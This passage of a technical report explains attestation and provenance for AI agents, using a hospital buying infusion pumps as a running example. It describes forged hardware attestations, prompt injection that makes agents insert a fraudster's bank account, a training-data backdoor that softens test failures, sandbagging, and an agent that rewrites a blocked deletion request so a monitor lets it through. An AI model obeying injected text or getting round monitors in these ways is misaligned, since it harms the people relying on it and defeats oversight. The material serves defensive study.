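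KNOX also records what the agent does with its tools. Before the agent reads any outside document, a planning model lists the tool calls the task needs. A monitor then compares each call with the plan. If a hidden instruction in the pump report told the translation agent to email the document to a competitor, the monitor would block the call and record the attempt. In tests it blocked every unplanned call, though the tools were simulations that returned placeholder replies.

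The record is a chain of hashes, like the tamper-evident logs described earlier. But the translation company can't rewrite and re-sign it, because the signing key never leaves the protected machine and the measured software has no function for rewriting entries. As with the VET framework, the company can still run the job several times and show the hospital only the run it prefers.

Parts of KNOX still depend on detection. It uses another language model to judge whether each disclosure of personal data breaks privacy law. This judge caught between 81.8% and 100% of violations, depending on which model ran the agent. The signature proves which model made the judgement, but the judgement may be wrong. The processor's report also doesn't directly confirm that the machine installed KNOX's limits on access to the operating system, which Duddu and colleagues leave for future work.

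### One hardware signature for several customers

Suppose the laboratory wants to keep a detailed test log private, but four hospitals each have a question about it, such as whether the pumps drifted in the cold. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a model inside a TEE that reads such a document and answers questions about it. The server's operator sees neither the document nor the questions.

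The software hashes the weights once at start-up, which took 58 to 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each answer *y* it then signs

H(*π*, *s*_in, *s*_M, *y*)

together with a nonce. The instructions to the model are *π*, the signed hash of the private inputs is *s*_in, and the signed hash of the weights is *s*_M.

The software hashes each hospital's question and answer into a Merkle tree, and the processor signs only the root, which avoids a separate hardware signature for each hospital. With four hospitals, each one needs just two other hashes to check its answer against the signed root. If the software salts each question and answer before hashing, a hospital can't learn anything from those hashes about what the others asked.

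In tests with two to six customers, hardware signatures and hashing added 0.07–0.13% to the running time. Signing with a key in protected memory, as KNOX does, reduced this to 0.003–0.005%.

Keeping the model's own answers from revealing the log takes much more time. When Duddu and He used hostile questions, ordinary models repeated protected details word for word in 57–100% of answers. Extra training and a filter reduced this to about 1%. But the filter is another language model, and it takes 8.6 seconds to check an answer that took two or three seconds to write. The leakage figures count only details that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive, so true leakage could be higher. The software also signs a record of the filter's check, so the laboratory can confirm that the operator didn't switch the filter off.

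### What the hospital can now rely on

With its translation, the hospital's agent could receive evidence like this, shown in simplified form:

```
processor's report:
  launch measurement: (hash of the start-up software)
  debugging: off
  report data: (hash of the nonce and the public key)
GPU's report:
  model: H100
  secure boot: on
  debugging: off
  firmware: (matches Nvidia's reference values)
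record signed inside the protected machine:
  weights: (hash of Polyglot-L)
  input: (hash of the instructions and the German text)
  output: (hash of the English text)
```

If every check succeeds, the agent can trust that software with a known hash, running on a machine with genuine Intel and Nvidia chips, loaded the public weights of Polyglot-L and used them to translate this German text into this English text.

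That is much more than the hospital could learn from the text alone. API-TAIL can only show that a service sometimes uses the wrong model, while this evidence concerns one particular report. If the company runs a smaller model or a quantised copy, the weights hash won't match. If somebody changes a drift of 12% to 4% after the model has finished, the output hash won't match.

The statement depends on the software as well as the hashes. A program could load the right weights, hash them, and then quantise them in memory to save money. The launch measurement would identify this program, but someone would have to read its source code to discover the quantisation. The statement also depends on the chips' signing keys staying secret, and researchers have extracted such keys from some processors.

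If the translation company wants to keep its instructions to the model private, it could publish only their hash. The hospital could then check that the company used the same instructions as for other customers. But the hospital couldn't tell from the hash what the instructions say, and they might tell the model to make failed tests sound minor.

The hospital must also be able to reproduce the text that was hashed. The model's input combines its instructions with text extracted from the German PDF, so a hash of the PDF won't match the input hash. Either the company must send the exact input and output text, or the measured software must convert the files itself and record the files' hashes.

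The hospital wasn't connected to the machine that produced the translation sent with the supplier's quotation, but the supplier can forward the signed evidence for the hospital to check offline. Without a nonce from the hospital, this evidence shows how the translation was produced but not when.

### What protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the performance of the same workloads with protection on and off. The tests ran on one server with Intel processors and eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. The main model was MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters and uses 6 billion of them for each token.

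| Model and software | GPUs | Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 4 | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 8 | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 8 | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | 14.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 8 | 32,768 tokens in, 2,048 out | None measurable |
| Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | 1 | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | Under 1% |
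| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |

The first two rows are medians of five runs, and the next two are single runs that could be off by about two percentage points. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which publishes attestation software, so they have an interest in reporting low figures, but they also published the unfavourable results.

Protection hardly slows calculation inside a GPU. The cost arises when commands or data move between chips, because they have to cross an encrypted link. Sending one command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. When Qwen3.5-9B ran on common serving software, each step required about 185 commands, which added

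185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this by sending many commands as one bundle.

The 34–39% loss with Qwen3-8B has another cause. Serving software normally copies each new token out of the GPU while the GPU works on the next one. With protection on, the standard software waited for each copy to finish, so the GPU was often idle. The adapted software copies in the background again, but the main serving programs did not yet include this change in mid-2026.

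With several GPUs, some overhead remains regardless of the software, because the GPUs exchange intermediate results over encrypted links. Most of it arises while the model processes the prompt, so it matters less when the answer is long. A translation is about as long as its source, so the overhead for the pump report should be only a few percent. For a two-line reply that confirms a price, it would be closer to the 14.4% case.

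These measurements exclude attestation and the time to start a protected machine. *OpenPcc* measured a complete service running Llama-3 8B, a small model, on the older H100. With protection, the median wait for the first token was 6.7% longer and text generation was 3.8% slower. Nvidia also reports low single-digit percentage losses for Blackwell.

### Who publishes the reference values

A verifier that knows the launch measurement but not what it should be can't conclude anything. Each expected value has to come from someone:

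| Value | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| Certificates and firmware hashes for the chips | Intel, AMD and Nvidia |
| Launch measurement | Whoever publishes the software, or anyone who can rebuild it |
| Hash of open weights | Anyone who downloads them |
| Hash of secret weights | The model's developer |

To check the launch measurement independently, the hospital or an auditor has to build the software from its source code and get exactly the same bytes as the company did. This is difficult because, as Asad and colleagues note, a timestamp inside a program or a library whose version the developers didn't fix is enough to change the result. If the company won't publish its source code, the hospital can only confirm that the program hasn't changed since an earlier measurement, without knowing what the program does.

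The hospital can download Polyglot-L's weights and compute the hash itself. Secret weights need a more complex arrangement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design involving a model owner, a data owner and a service provider, none of whom wants to trust the others with its secrets.

Suppose the translation company rents a developer's secret model and runs it in a cloud data centre. The developer uploads encrypted weights, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation report shows the approved software. Neither the cloud provider nor the translation company sees the decrypted weights. The developer is also a relying party, because it needs evidence that the machine won't leak them.

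The hospital can compare the weights hash in its evidence with one the developer has published. This would expose a translation company that resells a cheaper model under the developer's brand. It wouldn't expose a developer that publishes the hash of a small model under the name of a large one, a limitation shared by the commitments in zero-knowledge proofs.

### What happens when the model changes

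If the developer of Polyglot-L corrects a single weight, the hash changes completely. A hospital that still has the old hash on its list will reject a genuine translation, and its agent can't tell an updated model from a substituted one. If a service changes its model every few weeks, someone has to keep updating the list.

The hospital could accept anything an approved developer has signed, instead of listing every hash. AMD's processors support this for the launch measurement. The software's owner signs the expected measurement, and the processor won't start a virtual machine whose measurement doesn't match. The report then includes a hash of the owner's public key, which the hospital can check against a short list of approved owners.

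The same idea could work for weights. The measured software could contain the developer's public key and load only weights that the developer has signed. The launch measurement would then stay the same when the model changes, so the hospital would not need to do anything.

This is convenient, but the hospital now accepts versions it has never examined. Someone who stole the developer's signing key could approve a malicious model. The translation company could also keep using an old signed version with a known fault, so the hospital should require a minimum version number. For important work it may prefer a fixed hash, because good results from testing Polyglot-L 4.0 on German medical reports don't automatically apply to version 4.1.

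Firmware updates cause a similar problem. AMD's chips derive a new signing key when their firmware changes, and AMD needs time to issue the new certificates. In the meantime, a chip can run the new firmware and still sign with the old key. A verifier that requires the newest version immediately after an update would reject machines that already run it.

### Where attestation is available

Hospitals and translation companies can already rent most of the hardware. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer confidential computing in their clouds, and Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell GPUs can sign reports about themselves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to use accelerators that lack this feature by attaching them to a TEE on the main processor, though the accelerators then provide no evidence of their own.

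Some AI companies have built or designed attested services, which *OpenPcc* compares on the basis of public documents:

| Service | Hardware | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips | The software images, but only part of the source code |
| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD processors and Google's TPU chips | Neither the programs nor their source code |
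| Anthropic's confidential inference | A high-level design only | Neither programs nor source code |
| OpenPcc | Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs | The full source code of a research prototype |

Apple makes the chips, issues their certificates and runs the service, so a user who doubts Apple has no independent party to turn to. Intel and Nvidia also certify their own chips, but a different company usually runs the model.

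These services are mainly meant to keep users' prompts private. The comparison covers seven properties, such as encryption, anonymity and software that outsiders can rebuild, but none concerns which weights produced an answer. KNOX and the Trusted Model Environment do provide evidence of which weights were used, but both are research prototypes, and the researchers plan to release the code when the papers are published. A translation company wanting to give the hospital a signed hash of its weights today could rent the machines, but it would probably have to write its own software to produce the hash.

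## Forged attestations and the defences against them

The evidence for the hospital's translation depends on signing keys inside the chips. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that break the protection on widely used server processors. Several of them let an attacker sign false attestation reports.

### What a stolen key can sign

Normally, only the chip maker's protected code can use an attestation key, and that code reports what it has measured. Anyone who extracts the key can sign a report with any contents.

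Suppose the translation company extracts the key from one of its own servers. It could then sign a report showing the launch measurement the hospital expects, debugging off and current firmware for a machine with no protection. The nonce wouldn't prevent this, because the company could include it in the forged report. The company could also sign a record that Polyglot-L translated the German text, even if a cheap model had translated it or an employee had changed a drift of 12% to 4%. And it could read everything the hospital encrypted for the supposedly protected machine.

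With one key, the company can forge attestations for any number of machines. It can buy a server with a genuine processor, so it doesn't have to break into anyone else's. A hospital that accepts every processor with a valid certificate is therefore trusting everyone who has physical control of such a processor.

### Four attacks compared

The three attacks from autumn 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. Between them, they affect two generations of memory, DDR4 and the newer DDR5. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

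| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Hardware affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | A key that can sign any SGX report |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Physical, possibly brief | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory, including the ability to corrupt or replay it |
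| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | A key that can sign any SGX or TDX report; on AMD, keys held by software inside the protected machine |
| Milan extraction (May 2026) | Control of the server's software | No special hardware | AMD's EPYC Milan processors | A root secret that allows valid reports for any firmware version |

WireTap broke the attestation system for SGX, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed another attack, Battering RAM. The same team had published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024. Software fixes from Intel and AMD did not stop Battering RAM.

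TEE.fail matters most for AI services because it works on the confidential virtual machines they use. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They also extracted Intel keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so a hospital that rejects outdated machines could still accept a forged report.

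On AMD's processors, they extracted a signing key from ordinary cryptographic software inside a confidential virtual machine. This is narrower than stealing the chip's attestation key, but it could be just as harmful to the hospital. Someone who stole KNOX's signing key this way could sign false records of the model's work, and the processor's genuine report would still authenticate the key.

The attack also defeats GPU attestation. Intel explains in its documentation that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE, and that the processor provides the measurements needed to trust it. Chuang and colleagues presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, then ran workloads with no TEE protection. The GPU attestation in the hospital's evidence could therefore be genuine but describe an H100 that never processed the pump report.

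The Milan attack needs no physical access. An AMD chip's signing key changes with its firmware, so a key stolen from old firmware shouldn't be able to sign as new firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) defeats this safeguard by extracting the root secret itself.

AMD told the researchers that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attack depends on first exploiting a known flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes that first step as a legacy attack that firmware has blocked since 2021. Updated firmware protects an honest operator from intruders, but the hospital wants to know whether the operator is honest. Someone with the root secret can sign a report that falsely lists the newest firmware, so the hospital's safest response is to refuse reports from Milan processors for important work.

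### The makers' reply

Intel and AMD don't dispute the physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that Intel's protection doesn't cover such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason.

Asad and colleagues argue that the new attacks confirm AMD's decision to leave physical access out of its threat model. In most clouds, one company owns the server and also runs the hypervisor. AMD's model trusts that company to guard the hardware, but not to run the software honestly.

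The argument works when the server's owner has nothing to gain from an attack. But *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEEs as a way to separate who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Many applications use TEEs for that reason, and Chuang and colleagues found that the makers' assumptions clearly do not match these uses.

The gap is especially wide between agents. If the translation company owns its server, the company that the hospital wants to check also has physical access to the machine. The equipment costs at most $1,000, while the order is worth €480,000, and the company could keep using the stolen key with other customers. *Attestable Audit* (2026) therefore recommends against letting anyone with an incentive to cheat host the machine, and suggests a neutral cloud provider instead.

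A fix will probably require new processors, because Intel has indicated that an update can't change how existing chips encrypt memory. Current server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place produces the same encrypted value until the key changes. Chuang and colleagues report that an earlier version of SGX for personal computers avoided this weakness but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. The server version supports up to 1 TB.

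### Proving where a machine is

Until better chips arrive, the main defence is to accept reports only from machines that somebody trustworthy guards:

| Defence | How it helps | What else the hospital must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A second security chip shows that the machine belongs to a cloud provider | The provider's guards and certificates, and the second chip |
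| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Members verify and register where particular processors are | The members and their inspections |
| Platform ownership endorsement | A signed statement names the machine's owner | The signer, and the owner's physical security |
| TEE Anchor | An organisation signs the IDs of the processors it manages | The organisation's signing key and physical security |
| Firmware update | Fixes some software flaws | Nobody new |
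| Revocation | Rejects keys known to be stolen | Whoever maintains the list |

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) introduces the first method. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that records and signs what the machine loaded at start-up. In this design, the cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the hospital checks that the TPM's report and the processor's report describe the same machine. Without this check, the translation company could combine the TPM report from a rented cloud machine with a processor report from a server in its own office.

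One defence relies on the assumption that a cloud provider would lose more from damage to its reputation than it could gain by tampering with a customer's machine. The prototype runs on Intel TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't yet provide all the measurements it needs.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance shares the name but uses a different method. Several organisations maintain a registry that links processors to physical locations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that only the level based on human witnesses was operating. Inspecting processors one by one is slow, and an inspection can't rule out later tampering.

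*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed endorsement that links a machine's ID to a named owner. The owner, a cloud provider or a fleet manager signs it, not Intel. The hospital compares the ID in the endorsement with the one in the attestation evidence.

AMD has a narrower equivalent, a special signing key that shows which registered cloud provider a report came from. TEE Anchor works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, uses the unique ID that each processor already has:

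1. An organisation reads the ID of each processor it manages, from evidence that the chip maker has signed.
2. It signs a certificate that contains the ID.
3. The hospital verifies the machine's attestation report as usual.
4. It then verifies the organisation's certificate and checks that the two IDs match.

This can work even when an attacker has a stolen attestation key. The maker's certificate links that key to the processor it came from, so a forged report can still be traced to the attacker's own processor. The attacker now needs a key from a processor that the organisation has endorsed, and can't just buy any genuine processor.

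The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel processors in Sakurai's tests. By comparison, Rezabek and colleagues give figures of about 300 milliseconds for a report from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical TPM. The Arm test used an emulator because no commercial hardware was available.

Any organisation, including the translation company, can use TEE Anchor. If the company endorses its own server, the certificate shows only that the company claims to manage the machine, which the hospital already knew. The endorsement is useful only if it comes from someone the hospital trusts to keep the company away from the hardware.

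Physical security also does little against a software-only attack like the one on Milan. An intruder or dishonest administrator might carry it out on an endorsed server without entering the building.

### Recovering from a stolen key

If firmware has a flaw, the maker can release an update and stop trusting older versions. This works if the attacker has only keys derived from the old firmware, but not if the attacker has the root secret, which also produces the keys for later versions.

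Revoking a processor's certificate lets verifiers reject that processor. Intel publishes lists of revoked certificates and current security information for verifiers. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a guide to its attestation results, includes fields that show whether a certificate has been revoked and why. But someone has to discover that a key was stolen before the certificate can be revoked. KU Leuven warns that an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, and a translation company that has stolen the key from its own processor has no reason to report it.

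An organisation that uses TEE Anchor can revoke its endorsement of a machine without waiting for the chip maker. It should also revoke its endorsement when it sells a server, because the buyer could extract the key and still appear to be under the organisation's protection.

Intel's endorsements are harder to withdraw because they have no built-in revocation channel. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods, but Intel's software defaults to five years. The owner can reset a machine to give it a new ID, but a thief with a key for the old ID could still use the old endorsement until it expires. This can be prevented only if Intel revokes the processor's certificate or the hospital learns of the problem some other way.

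Once the hospital learns that a key has been stolen, it also has to reconsider old evidence signed with it, because the thief can backdate a new report. An independent timestamp could show that a translation's evidence existed before the theft, but only if somebody knows when the theft happened. The hospital should also assume that the thief has read anything it sent to the affected machine, because revoking the key can't make those documents secret again.

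### A cloud provider and a stranger's server

If the translation company rents a confidential virtual machine from an established cloud provider, physical attacks pose a limited threat to the hospital's evidence. The company can't reach the hardware, and the provider has little interest in who sells infusion pumps. KU Leuven points out that maintenance staff and government surveillance remain possible threats. These matter more for a hospital's confidential documents than for a price.

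The hospital still needs proof that the machine is in that cloud. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares what several providers sign:

| Provider | Signed evidence that it holds the machine | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nitro | Yes | Does not encrypt memory, so its protection depends on Amazon |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes | Customers can't match Microsoft's running software to its published source code |
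| Google Cloud, standard TDX and SEV-SNP machines | No | The reviewer could produce an identical-looking report in a basement |
| OVH and OpenMetal | No | A report looks the same as one from an attacker's own server |

According to the review, Google was reportedly working on such evidence, and its separate Confidential Space service already provided a Google-signed token. The hospital should check what a provider currently offers before relying on this table.

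The attacks are much more damaging when an unknown operator uses its own machine. Several blockchain networks allowed this by admitting any computer with a valid attestation report. The review found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had further controls on who could join or added them.

For the hospital, an attestation from a stranger's server is now weak evidence if the stranger has a strong reason to cheat. It may still deter a company that would quietly switch to a cheaper model but wouldn't tamper with hardware. The hospital could order the same translation from several independent operators and investigate any important differences, since one honest operator could expose a false figure. But each extra operator could also leak the document. A cryptographic proof from a system such as Sable doesn't depend on who owns the server, so it may be better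 for the one report that decides the order.

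## What a valid proof does not show

Even if nobody has stolen a key or tampered with a server, and every check on the pump order succeeds, the hospital could still lose €480,000 or buy pumps that drift. An attacker's text may be steering the supplier's genuine agent, the translator's genuine weights may contain a fault, or a genuine agent may make a mistake. In each case, the evidence passes the same checks as it would for an honest and correct quotation.

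### A genuine agent that follows the wrong instructions

Suppose a fraudster sends the supplier's agent an enquiry with a hidden instruction to put a new bank account in every quotation. The agent obeys, and its runtime signs the result. The agent's credential is still valid because the agent is allowed to quote prices. If it runs in a TEE, the attestation shows the right software, the right weights, and the exact input and output.

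Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, calls this a hijacked authorized agent and describes how it could occur on shared supercomputers. A researcher asks an agent to find out why a job failed in project A. The job's log contains an attacker's instruction to read files from project B. If the researcher belongs to both projects, the computer lets the agent read them and records nothing unusual. The login identifies the researcher, and file permissions determine what they may open, but neither records which task they gave the agent.

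Li reports no attack rates, but similar attacks have happened. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) lists a 2025 case in which a malicious post in a public code repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents.

The April 2026 survey *AI Identity* argues that treating correct cryptography as evidence of correct behaviour is a category error. Provenance shows where an agent came from and how its makers built it, all before the agent read the fraudster's enquiry. A TEE confirms that the expected code is running, but that code can still carry out the attacker's instruction. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an agent had permission to open a database, even if the agent opened it to steal data. These checks don't examine why an agent acts, so they can all pass when its reason is bad.

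The argument is sound, but the hospital can often protect itself without knowing why an agent acts. A bribed salesperson can also sign a valid quotation, and companies deal with this by limiting what one person can commit them to. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly examines what authority untrusted content can cause an agent to use, and whether that authority is limited and traceable. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model submitted the same action with a broad credential and with one limited to the task, and the credential's scope determined whether the action went through. If the supplier's finance department had signed a list of its bank accounts, the hospital could reject the fraudster's account even though the agent's signature was valid.

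The evidence is also useful after an attack, but only once someone notices the wrong bank account. The supplier can then compare its enquiries with the signed hash of the agent's input to confirm which enquiry contained the instruction. After that, it can revoke the agent's credential and warn other customers.

### Injection attempts on Moltbook

Such instructions can be common where strangers' agents read each other's messages, as on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam counted 506 prompt injection attempts in the 72 hours after the site's launch in January 2026, or 2.6% of the 19,802 posts they collected. One account made 60 posts, nearly all duplicates, with hidden instructions to upvote the post and follow a particular agent.

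Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate over a longer period in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*. They flagged 9,247 posts from 1,746 accounts, or 0.35% of 2.6 million posts over 78 days. They searched for 11 text patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions", so they probably missed reworded attacks and may have flagged some harmless posts.

Both figures are counts of attempts, not of agents that obeyed. Researchers at Zenity Labs measured compliance more directly by posting links to their own harmless website. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook the thriving social network for AI agents*, more than 1,000 agent endpoints visited the site within a week. Posts that told a story worked, while crude injections mostly didn't.

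Signatures on the posts would not have prevented this, because the attacks came from the accounts themselves. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says the most prolific manipulators "were instructed to have this behaviour". Identity does help with blocking them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) links two campaigns to named accounts, and blocking the account with 60 posts would have removed about 12% of the injection attempts in the first count. But its owner could have opened another account unless new accounts were costly or tied to a real organisation.

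Account names on Moltbook were also unreliable. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a security researcher gained access to the tokens that agents used to log in. Anyone with these tokens could have posted as somebody else's agent. Signing posts with well-protected keys would have made this impersonation harder.

### Genuine weights that contain a fault

Suppose someone with access to Polyglot-L's training data planted a backdoor by adding examples that teach the model to describe test failures more mildly whenever a certain manufacturer's name appears. The weights hash still matches the developer's published value because the backdoor is part of the published model. A replay gives the same softened translation, and a zero-knowledge proof confirms that the committed weights produced it.

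The weights hash becomes useful once somebody discovers the fault, like a batch number in a medicine recall. The hospital can search its records for every translation made with those weights, order replacements, and refuse that version in future. Without the hash, it would have to rely on the translation company to remember which model it used for each job.

### A genuine agent that makes a mistake

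German uses a comma as the decimal mark. If the laboratory writes that it tested a pump at "1,250 ml/h", it means 1.25 millilitres per hour. A translation agent that copies the number unchanged gives English readers a rate a thousand times too high. Nobody has attacked the agent or tampered with its weights, and every signature is valid.

Reid and colleagues note that language models also fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, react to small changes in wording and often misstate their confidence. A valid proof can't prevent these errors, but it can help identify who made them. The laboratory's signature shows that the German figure was correct, and the translator's shows which company introduced the error, so the hospital knows whom to ask for a correction.

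The company could also prove that it ran a fact-checker before releasing the translation. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) run an agent and an open-source checking program inside a TEE. The hardware signs a report that covers the program's code, the input and the response. Running inside the TEE took 34% longer on average.

The checker can still be wrong. In tests by Jin and colleagues, a fact-checking program called Loki caught 81% of false statements, but 29% of the statements it flagged as false were true. A dishonest company could also study the open-source program and write answers that pass it. The researchers therefore warn against presenting their system as proof of safety.

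### Binding training and test results to a model

The weights hash identifies Polyglot-L but does not show how its developer trained it or how well it translates. Property attestation ties such facts to the hash. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Like KNOX, it signs hashes of a protected machine's inputs and outputs, but it covers training and evaluation as well as answers.

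Polyglot-L's developer could use it to produce a chain of three proofs:

1. The fine-tuning proof covers the base model, the training data, the settings and the resulting weights.
2. The evaluation proof covers those weights, a test set and the score.
3. The translation proof covers the same weights, the German text and the English text.

The hospital checks that the same weights hash appears in all three. As with a zero-knowledge commitment, this links the score to the model that translated the hospital's report. The hospital also gets a hash of the training data, and the developer doesn't have to reveal the data.

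The data is harder to hash than the weights. Training sets are often too large for protected memory, so the software reads one record at a time from an ordinary disk, usually in random order. A dishonest operator could let the software hash the honest file, then swap records before training reads them. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of use. An ordinary hash of the whole sequence would depend on the order, so PAL\*M combines the records by multiplication:

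dataset hash = h(*d*₁, 1) × h(*d*₂, 2) × … × h(*d*ₙ, *n*) mod *q*.

Here *d*ᵢ is record *i*, h turns a record and its position in the file into a large number, and *q* is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplying in a different order doesn't change the product, but replacing a record does. Including the position also makes it possible to detect an operator who returns record 7 when the software requests record 3.

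This takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, which is small compared with training but noticeable in quick operations. The table gives the share of the total running time that the evidence took up:

| Operation | Data in protected memory | Data read from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
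| A general knowledge test | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
| A German–English translation test | 0.1–0.4% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Single answers | 46–66% | Not applicable |
| A chat session with 50 prompts | 4–11% | Not applicable |

A 66% share means the work took about three times as long, 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5. Most of the extra time went on hashing the weights, and a service could reuse that hash as KNOX does. The figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself. The security argument also excludes physical attacks, so someone with a stolen Intel key could forge these proofs too.

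A valid proof of training may not reveal the backdoor. The hospital learns the hash of the training data, but someone has to read the data to find the examples that soften test failures. A high score doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because the test set may never mention the manufacturer whose name triggers it.

Keeping a test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model specifically to pass it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lets an auditor load a confidential test set into a TEE, where the developer can't read it. Each later answer comes with evidence that it came from the model that received the published score. The prototype ran without a GPU and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU, so PAL\*M is a better guide to what this would cost today. The paper also mentions research on models that deliberately underperform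 in evaluations. The attestation for such a model would be valid, but the score would understate what the model can do.

### Tracing permission and data for each action

Provenance can also help control what a hijacked agent does. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program from September 2026 that sits between an agent and its tools. Before each tool call, the program checks who authorised the action and where its data came from. It uses fixed rules, so an attacker can't change the result with persuasive text.

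Permission can come from the agent operator's settings or from an approval a person gives through the agent's software. Each approval covers one exact request, including details such as the recipient. By default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. If the pump report contained the sentence "Finance has approved payment to this new account", AGATE would not count it as an approval, because text in a document can't create one.

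For data, AGATE records the files an agent reads and breaks their contents into overlapping pieces of 12 characters. It then checks the agent's outgoing messages for those pieces before they are sent. If the purchasing agent copied a sentence from a competitor's confidential bid into an email to the supplier, the pieces would match and AGATE could block the email.

Zhang and colleagues assembled 153 records of attack chains, in which several ordinary-looking steps combine to cause harm. That is the number of attacks collected, including some that the agents refused, not the number that AGATE blocked. The evidence of protection comes from 12 business tasks, such as issuing refunds and deleting mail, run with simulated tools. On a platform where AGATE could block actions, the agent made the call the attack was meant to trigger in 2 of the 12 tasks. On another platform, where AGATE could only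 flag actions, the agent made that call in all 12.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The platforms differed in other ways, and an instruction that carried the attack scenario to the agent reached only the platform without blocking. One of the two calls on the blocking platform was a legitimate message to the right person.

The other was a real failure. The task was to delete mail permanently only if the user had given standing permission, and an attacker's file falsely stated that they had. AGATE refused the first attempt. The agent then rewrote the request's details. They no longer matched the recorded text, and the deletion call went through.

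AGATE's difficulty recognising rewritten text is a serious weakness for the hospital because translation rewrites everything. The English version of a confidential German bid shares few 12-character pieces with the original, so AGATE would probably not recognise it. Zhang and colleagues list translation among the changes that can evade their check.

AGATE also blocks some legitimate work. It refused eight actions across 11 harmless file-processing tasks, with at least one refusal in six of them. Five refusals came from legitimate reuse of content, two came from files that merely shared a name, and one correctly followed the operator's rule. The evaluation did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

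Protection against forged permission depends on how narrowly the operator sets the rules. In a refund task with a similar forged approval, AGATE refused the refund when the operator had approved no tools in advance. If the operator had allowed the refund tool for general use, the permission check would have passed, leaving only the data check. Hospitals therefore have a reason to approve specific payments, even though this takes more staff time.

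### What testing and monitoring have to do

A monitor can compare what an agent does with the task it received. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AEGIS, built for shared supercomputers. Each agent starts with a list of the files, network addresses and tools that its task needs. A program on each machine watches the agent's requests to the operating system and signs regular reports. A central service compares these reports with the list and can slow the agent down, suspend it, or stop it and revoke its credentials.

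*AI Identity* calls for research on connecting monitoring to the proofs described earlier, so that signs of hijacking lead to revocation. When monitoring shows that an agent should be stopped, the credential identifies which agent it is.

The limits alone caught 75% of the attacks in Li and colleagues' tests. Adding patterns from known attacks raised this to 100%, with no false alarms on the harmless work they tried. But the researchers tested only four types of attack, which they implemented themselves, and new attacks may not fit the known patterns. A monitor like this could stop the supplier's agent from contacting an unknown server, but it would not stop a quotation with the wrong bank account, because writing quotations is the agent's job.

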